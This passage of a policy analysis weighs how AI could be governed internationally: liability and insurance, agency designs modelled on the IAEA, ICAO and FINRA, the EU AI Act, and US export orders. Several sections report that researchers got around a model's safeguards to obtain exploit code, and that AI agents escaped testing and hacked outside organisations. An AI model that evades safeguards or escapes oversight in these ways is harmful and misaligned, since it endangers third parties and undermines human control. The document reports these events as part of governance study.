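For the smaller accident, the treaty more than triples the company's incentive to be careful, bringing it up to the full expected harm. For the catastrophe, it cuts the incentive by nine-tenths, because the cap lowers the company's expected payments by more than better collection raises them. The cap would have to be at least $15 billion to avoid weakening the incentive. There is precedent for that amount, since the American nuclear industry's pool now provides about $16 billion. Reactor owners would contribute most of it only after an accident at any of their plants, which gives each owner a financial interest in its competitors' safety. That interest would be useful among AI developers too, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies to share the cost, compared with around 90 American reactors.

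Insurance also changes who faces these costs. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, taking precautions saves it no money. Insurers would have to inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more, as they do with factories and ships. They have long records of fires and shipwrecks but none of AI catastrophes, so their prices for the worst risks would be little more than guesses.

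Drafters could keep the insurance requirement and leave liability above it unlimited, as Germany and Japan do for nuclear operators. The company would again stand to lose its $50 billion, but not the other $950 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has money. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might qualify. But such awards would be hard to collect abroad because many courts refuse to enforce foreign punitive damages.

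Only a government could pay close to $1 trillion. If a treaty made each state liable for damage beyond what its developers' insurance covers, as the space convention makes states liable for private launches, governments would have a strong financial reason to regulate those developers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty in 1972, when both were launching satellites that could fall on any country, including each other's. The United States and China might see a similar mutual risk in AI, but they could owe far more than the C$3 million that the Soviet Union paid Canada.

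## The regulator: what an international agency can and cannot be given

Someone has to issue the licences, read the incident reports and check the insurance certificates. Inside a country this is usually an agency, which may also write rules, demand information, decide who has broken the rules, fine companies and order them to stop. International bodies have held each of these five powers, but mostly over states that had agreed to it, and they have seldom had any means of dealing with a refusal to comply.

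### Five powers and the bodies that have held them

Governments give up the power to write rules more readily than other powers, because they can keep the right to opt out. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless most member countries object, and a country that will not follow one has to notify ICAO how its own rules differ. The World Health Organization's constitution lets its assembly pass health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected a set of amendments this way in July 2025. Both systems treat silence as consent, which would suit AI because a standard that every country had to ratify could be out of date before it applied.

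Governments can also set up a standards body without a treaty. Trager points out that the G7 created the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, with a short paragraph in a 1989 summit declaration. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001, and about 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards. He thinks governments could set up an AI standards body the same way within months.

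The power to demand information usually rests on a treaty, and the 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs has an unusual remedy for governments that don't report. Each country sends the International Narcotics Control Board an estimate of the medical drugs it will need. If a government sends nothing, the board makes the estimate itself, and other countries may not knowingly export more than that amount. If a country refused to declare its chips, an AI agency could similarly estimate how many it needs, and exporters could treat the estimate as a limit.

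Tribunals decide cases between states and companies if both have consented. Under many investment treaties, a foreign investor can take a government to arbitration, and more than 150 countries have promised to enforce the awards of tribunals set up under a 1965 convention. Yet Spain has spent years resisting payment of more than €1 billion in awards to renewable energy investors, who have had to look for Spanish assets to seize abroad.

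The EU's Court of Justice can order a state to stop an activity and fine it for refusing, because the member states gave it both powers by treaty. In May 2021, in a dispute between Poland and the Czech Republic, the court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the border. Poland refused, and in September the court fined it €500,000 a day. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission withheld €68.5 million from EU funds due to Poland. Mining never stopped, and the two governments settled their dispute in February 2022.

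The Commission could collect the fine because it held money that Poland wanted. An AI agency could copy this by taking a deposit from each state that joined. But the deposit would have to be enormous to matter to a government that hoped to win the AI race, and Poland's example suggests that a state may pay and carry on.

The International Seabed Authority comes closest to a world regulator of companies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it signs contracts with companies to explore the deep seabed for minerals. It can suspend their work in an emergency and fine them for serious violations. States could agree to this partly because none of them owned the deep seabed, whereas every data centre on land is in some state's territory. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, and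 within days a Canadian company applied for one through its American subsidiary.

National regulators acting together can largely ground an airliner worldwide, though no international body has the power to do so. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and most of the world, including the United States, had followed by 13 March. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of an AI model whose risks were unacceptable. Such a pause could work as the 737 MAX grounding did, without a world authority, if each institute acted under its own country's law. However, each country would first have to pass a law giving its institute this power, and an institute's order would not stop a training run in another country.

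### How the atomic agency gets its powers

Supporters of a strong AI regulator most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its statute, which governments approved in 1956, provides for inspectors but generally lets them work only where a state has accepted them in a separate contract, a *safeguards agreement*. Most states signed theirs because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an AI treaty proposal from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the agency and the NPT rest on separate treaties. The agency existed for about 13 years before the NPT obliged states to accept its inspections, so an AI agency could also start with few powers and acquire more later.

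Under a typical agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material and the inspectors audit its accounts. They check whether a "significant quantity" is missing, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a first bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it.

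If the inspectors find a violation, the case goes through these steps:

1. They report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member countries.
2. The board decides by simple majority whether the state has complied. No country has a veto.
3. If the state has not complied, the board calls on it to put things right and reports it to the UN Security Council.
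4. The board can also cut off the agency's technical help. On its recommendation, the General Conference of all member countries can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.
5. Anything stronger, such as trade sanctions, is for the Security Council, where the veto applies, or for individual governments.

The agency can therefore demand information and judge compliance, but it cannot fine a government or order it to shut down a reactor.

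### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations, and therefore undeclared plutonium. When the agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

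A 1994 deal with the United States achieved more. North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. The board reported it to the Council again in February 2003. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later.

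Iran had more to lose, since it stayed in the NPT and depended on selling oil. In 2002 an opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The board found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it to the Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal with six powers that cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent and gave inspectors much closer access. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

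Iran then began to exceed the limits, and by mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in violation. Israel attacked the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

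In both cases, other governments provided the fuel oil, imposed the sanctions and dropped the bombs. The agency contributed evidence, which helped other states act but could not force them to, and could not stop the United States from abandoning a deal that Iran was keeping. The agency's wider record looks better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today, though American promises to defend allies probably account for part of this.

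### Whether AI is enough like nuclear technology

[Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, from the UN Foundation's newsletter, makes the usual case against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, and the agency's inspectors deal with scarce materials and state-run plants. AI is software that people can easily copy and modify, and it is already part of daily life. States also disagree about when AI becomes dangerous, whereas they agree that 8 kilograms of plutonium is dangerous.

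Supporters reply that inspectors would count chips instead of models, and Belfield bases his proposed International AI Agency on this idea. Counting chips is a good answer for large training runs, as long as they need thousands of chips, but no inspector can count the copies of a finished model.

A harder problem is that the NPT places few restrictions on the strongest states. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open to inspectors. An AI agency would be nearly useless if it inspected Brazil but let the United States and China choose what it saw. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but it had nuclear weapons to rely on instead.

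The best reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through treaties with each other, which they verified themselves rather than through the IAEA. They also limited those treaties to what they could check. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, they were divided on a ban on all nuclear tests by the number of yearly inspections on each other's territory, with the Americans wanting at least seven and the Soviets offering at most three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and allowed underground tests to continue. Washington and Beijing could also begin with what they can observe without entering each other's laboratories, such as very large data centres.

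*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also reconsiders an international monopoly, in which one body would develop the most advanced AI. This would need less intrusive monitoring than restrictions on many developers, but states would give up some sovereignty. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. An AI monopoly would raise the same problem, since the country in the lead would have to hand over its best models or ask its rivals to stop first.

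[Re]Group Playbook prefers ICAO as a model. At the Chicago conference in 1944, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate air routes and regulate fares. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted open competition. The delegates never settled this dispute, but they agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The newsletter likewise proposes that an AI agency set technical standards, while smaller groups of countries handle chip exports and access to computing power. This would make the agency easier to create, but it would also separate the standards from the trade that could give governments a reason to follow them.

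ICAO's approach also has the advantage of separating accident investigations from blame. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence. Developers might report more near misses to an AI agency that has no power to impose fines than to one they fear.

### The designs of 2026

Three heads of AI companies have each proposed a different kind of regulator. In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees securities brokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and it would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in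 the United States. The body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests, so the definition would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. If the danger grew, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

FINRA resembles an international body in its limited power to enforce penalties. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not sue to collect its own fines, so its main sanction is expulsion, which works only because federal law requires most brokers to belong. According to Fortune (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The White House was reportedly considering an AI body under the same commission. An international version could also expel a developer, but expulsion would work only if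 governments closed their markets to that developer.

Hassabis would apply his rules to frontier models from any country. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* objects that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The body could deter a Chinese company that wanted American customers from refusing, but would have much less effect on one that gave its model away.

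Amodei's FAA-style agency would give the government more power, letting it reverse a release as well as block one. According to The Decoder, outside testers would check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The FAA has power over Airbus, a European manufacturer, because American airlines need FAA approval to fly its planes, but the FAA relies heavily on checks by the European regulator. A US AI agency would have few foreign counterparts to rely on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also finds that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and that China has a similar problem.

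Altman's plan is the most international of the three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as an American-led forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. This is outcasting, and it works only while other countries need what the members can withhold. TechCentral reports that Chinese developers are approaching the frontier and that one of them, Zhipu, has released its latest model openly. As such free models improve, a country loses less when American companies cut it off.

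The proposals from governments and the UN are less specific. The "Call for Control" of September 2026 asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. It does not set the thresholds at which its proposed UN institution would convene states, according to Hindustan Times. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the original signatories. Guterres's November call for a framework also leaves open who would enforce it. In September, Türkiye had asked for a UN convention, Singapore for a framework convention and Britain for global principles, according to [Re]Group Playbook. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a UN dialogue in May 2027, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

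Law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If each country prefers restraint as long as the other does too, an agency would mainly have to supply trustworthy information, which the IAEA does fairly well. If either would rather race ahead while the other holds back, auditing would only reveal the cheating sooner, and the other country would still need a way to penalize it.

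| Design | What it copies | What would bind a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | FINRA | Exclusion from the US market, once testing becomes mandatory |
| Amodei's agency | FAA | US law, if the developer wants to release its model there |
| Altman's forum | Licensing, applied to countries as well as companies | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| Trager's standards body | FATF | Its own government's law, backed by other countries' trade restrictions |
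| Call for Control | No single body | Its own government's law, if that government acts |
| Guterres's framework | National safety regulators, loosely | Still open |
| Martin and Kelly's model | Independent auditing | Restraint by its own government |

The American designs would have some power over foreign developers but little legitimacy abroad. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding judge international standards. TechCentral notes that African governments would have no say in a body that could decide which models reach their markets. A UN institution would have far more legitimacy with such countries, but the current proposals would give it no power over developers.

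### Private regulators that work across borders

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets*. Governments would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which would write detailed rules and inspect its clients. The regulators would compete to meet the targets at the lowest cost, and a government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed them.

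One private regulator could hold licences from several governments. A developer would face one set of inspections instead of ten, and the governments would not have to create a common agency. Private companies may also find it easier than civil services do to hire technical experts. Ball's 2025 framework uses similar private bodies but makes participation voluntary and rewards it with protection from some lawsuits. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball adds that frontier AI creates too many kinds of risk for one licensing agency to handle, and that such an agency would concentrate too much power.

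The danger is that private regulators will compete for clients by being lenient. Suppose a regulator earns $20 million a year from each of five developers, and one threatens to move to a softer rival. Giving in would save $20 million. If the government has a 10 percent chance of noticing and would then withdraw the regulator's licence, giving in would also put its whole income of $100 million at risk, an expected loss of $10 million. The regulator therefore gives in. With 50 clients paying $2 million each, it would refuse, because it would face the same expected loss to save only $2 million. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so each would have a great deal of influence over its regulator.

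Licences from several governments would help. If ten governments each had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

and the expected loss would rise to $65 million, provided that the others also withdrew their licences when one did. Governments would need to agree on this beforehand.

Shipping has long used private regulators. Many governments let *classification societies*, such as Lloyd's Register, inspect ships on their behalf, and shipowners choose the society and pay it. The arrangement works across borders, but whether a careless society is held liable depends partly on which country's courts hear the case. An Italian society had certified the tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999, and France's highest court upheld the society's conviction in 2012. The same year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's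 claim against the society that had certified the *Prestige*.

Private regulators need a state to license them, check their work and make developers hire one. If China did not require its developers to take part, a private regulator licensed by thirty other governments would have no more power there than a UN agency would.

### How such bodies fail

An agency that tests unreleased models would hold secrets that companies and governments badly want. The Council on Foreign Relations expects it to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Member states may also misuse it. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which seemed to confirm Iraq's accusation that the inspectors were spies. The inspectors never returned under that mission, which the UN replaced the same year. An AI agency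 could reduce the risk by running its tests on the developer's premises and taking away only the results. But even the results could be dangerous if they showed how to make a model design a pathogen.

Deadlock is likely if every member has to agree. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but arms-producing countries including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The members agreed to spend two more years on proposals that might be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Majority voting, as on the IAEA's board, avoids this, though a state that expects to lose important votes may refuse to join. Members may also disagree about what the agency is for. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developed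 and developing countries see the risks of AI very differently.

Industry can also capture a regulator, so that it serves the companies it is supposed to control. The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for favourable-looking credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes funding the standards from outside the industry and letting companies pay only for shared testing equipment. The FAA shows the same risk, having left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that having no agency can be worse. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 after Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary. A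 private company's unverified claims thus influenced a public decision even though there was no agency to capture.

Finally, an agency may have powers that it cannot use. The IAEA has had the right to request special inspections for decades but has done so only twice, in Romania, which invited the inspection, and in North Korea, which refused it. Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, argues that international financial standards worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. An AI agency also needs people who can run its tests. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies, which now let outsiders examine their models only when they choose to. A treaty could make access compulsory, but an agency that could not hire enough of these experts would still have to rely on the developers to explain their models.

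## Using one large market's law in place of a treaty

An international agency has only the powers that governments give it. A government that controls something foreigners want can apply its own law to them without going through the agency. Such law is extraterritorial when it governs conduct or companies outside the state's territory. Its advantage over a treaty is that the state's own courts and officers can enforce it by blocking a sale at home or punishing a domestic supplier.

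A state with many well-off customers can let foreign companies sell to them only under its rules. A state can also forbid its own companies to supply products that are hard to get elsewhere. The European Union relies on its market of about 450 million people, while the United States controls most of the leading AI models and much of the technology behind advanced chips.

### What the EU can reach

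The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the Union and those whose systems produce output used there, as 高 notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). From December 2027, the Act's rules for hiring software would apply to a company in Seoul that ranked job applicants for a bank in Madrid, even if the company had no office in Europe. The Act covers a general-purpose model if its developer puts it on the European market. Most foreign developers that do so must name a representative in the Union.

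Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, but the EU can seize only what a company keeps in Europe. Suppose a developer owed €600 million and held €400 million in Europe. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so the EU would get the other €200 million only if the company chose to pay. It probably would if it expected to earn more than €200 million from future European sales.

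On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office has few people to study the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

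The EU's authority over a foreign developer comes from sales in Europe, but some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any sale. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, then asked both companies about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies, because it exempts some research.

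According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, and might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted that argument, European law would apply to part of a Californian laboratory's work because the laboratory sells in Europe. If they rejected it, a developer could do its most dangerous work before release without European oversight.

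### Whether developers follow EU rules elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through markets. A company that has to meet a rule in Europe may find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, and other governments may then copy the rule. Bradford expects the effect when a large market has strict rules and a capable regulator, customers cannot move away to escape the rules, and companies cannot cheaply make separate versions of their products.

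Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in Europe before the cost of a new safety rule. Following the rule only in Europe would cost $350 million a year, of which $200 million is for compliance and $150 million is for maintaining a separate European version. Following it worldwide would cost $300 million, so the company would do so. If a separate version cost only $20 million, the company would comply in Europe alone, for $220 million. If every way of complying cost more than $1 billion, it would leave Europe.

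Rules about testing a model or protecting its weights are the most likely to spread to other countries, because a developer trains a model once for all its customers but can change a label, a feature or the use of personal data country by country.

Two earlier cases fit this pattern, though both mainly concerned privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. That same week, OpenAI let users everywhere keep their chats out of training by turning off chat history, although it may have planned this anyway.

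Meta, by contrast, excluded European companies and residents from its 2024 licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. It did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. Europe thus lost access to the models, while the rest of the world got them unchanged.

The best evidence about the AI Act itself comes from a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, promising to assess and limit severe risks. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. People outside Europe probably benefit, since the signatories mostly sell the same models worldwide. But the leading signatories had already published safety frameworks, so the code may have changed little.

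### How Washington withdrew two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

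On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two of its AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

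Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly uses private “is-informed” letters to tell a chip exporter that it needs a licence to deal with a particular Chinese customer. The June letter was of this kind, but it covered every foreigner instead of a few customers.

It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the model itself stayed on the provider's computers. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department may have lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

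The order probably did little for security in the short run. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the Atlantic Council notes that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests.

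On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments. The government obtained them from a leading developer in 18 days.

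On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for official approval in July before releasing it broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps add up to licensing, even though the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licence requirement. The government finished a "voluntary framework" for new models in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, by the same analyst (Conner, 2026), notes that outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

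### Foreign users and governments

Customers abroad lost access to the models and had no say in the decision. Developers and companies in India had only just begun to experiment with them, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Stan reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) that within two days Indians were debating proposals for a $5 billion annual fund to build their own AI. A European Commission spokesman said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

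Foreign governments also depend on American companies, and sometimes on Washington, for access to the models they test. The EU's cybersecurity agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. The agency waited three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

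Britain's AI Security Institute tested earlier Anthropic models before their release, but in September it did not get Mythos 5.1. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it has not lost all access. But a treaty on frontier AI would need foreign experts with enough access to American models to check American claims about them.

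### Chips and the gap with China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The month before, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology, so they bind manufacturers in Taiwan.

The United States has applied this policy inconsistently. In 2025 it dropped a rule that would have extended chip controls to most of the world. It also banned and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Reddie writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that American controls on China have gone from one extreme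 to the other.

By late 2026 the American lead was short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

These figures do not prove that the controls failed. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up completely. A company short of chips can also publish an excellent model but be unable to serve hundreds of millions of users or run as many experiments as its rivals. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Still, a lead of three to seven months gives a government little time for, say, negotiating safety rules before a rival has the same abilities.

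The gap also limits what Washington can gain by withholding models, since a country that loses access to the best American model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause in access to American models may push foreign developers and governments towards Chinese ones.

The United States made a similar attempt in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that the policy failed because encryption became freely available worldwide, leaving American companies at a disadvantage with no real gain in security. Frontier models are easier to control than encryption as long as developers run them in data centres and sell only access, but that advantage lasts only while freely available models are clearly worse.

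### Retaliation and self-restraint

A foreign government can retaliate with export controls of its own. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences to export certain goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. The requirement closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. China suspended it for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce.

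The EU has to consider retaliation as well. Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal AI Act proceedings to raise tensions. A company facing a European fine can ask its own government for help. If the Commission expected a €600 million fine to provoke tariffs costing Europe €5 billion, it might settle for a warning. The law would still be legally enforceable, but its enforcement would depend on relations between the EU and the United States, much as a treaty's depends on relations between its parties.

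Neither instrument restrains the state that uses it. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The June order denied foreigners access to two models but left the US government free to build or use more dangerous ones.

### When one country's law leads to a treaty

Some unilateral rules have become international ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring double hulls on new tankers calling at American ports. Owners wanted ships that could trade anywhere, and in 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar worldwide standard.

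The EU had more trouble in 2012, when it began charging foreign airlines for the emissions of whole flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Congress let the US government forbid American airlines to do so. The EU suspended the charge for most intercontinental flights, but its law had given other governments a reason to negotiate, and in 2016 ICAO agreed on a scheme of its own. That scheme is weaker, since it mostly requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere and participation is voluntary until 2027.

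In both cases a foreign company could meet a published rule that also applied to domestic companies, so other governments had something to copy or bargain over. The AI policies differ in this respect:

| Policy | Is the standard public? | What can an excluded foreigner do to qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US double-hull rule | Yes | Build a ship that meets it |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Meet the same rules as a European company |
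| US order of June 2026 | No | Wait for Washington to grant a licence or lift the order |
| US chip controls on China | Mostly | Very little, because they depend mainly on the buyer's country |

The EU AI Act is the best candidate for a step toward international governance. Other governments can adopt its standards, and the European Commission could encourage this by accepting equivalent foreign regimes, much as New York can accept federal incident reports. The June order, which took the place of a treaty, solved Washington's immediate problem through a private settlement and offered foreign governments nothing they could join.

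Current US chip controls give China no reason to regulate its developers well, because doing so would not restore its access to chips. The Chips for Peace plan in Lawfare, like Belfield's plan, would instead tie access to an agreement among states. It would also let members share the benefits of AI. Washington would have to give up some freedom to favour its own companies, and it has little reason to do that while it is content with its lead. But it can offer the most while other countries still need its chips and models, and its shrinking lead suggests that the offer will become less valuable if it waits.

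## States that refuse, cheat or leave

A treaty on AI would have to deal with states that never sign, violators too strong to punish, and members that leave lawfully and then do what the treaty forbade. By contrast, a company in California cannot refuse American law or withdraw from it by giving notice, and it is weaker than the government that enforces it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed attempts to deal with states that refuse, cheat or leave. It drafts a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, and defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would require much more of states than most proposals do, so states would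 be more tempted to cheat, which makes it a good test of what enforcement can do.

### What the draft forbids

The limits depend on the amount of computation used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a government must first submit the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site.
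- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
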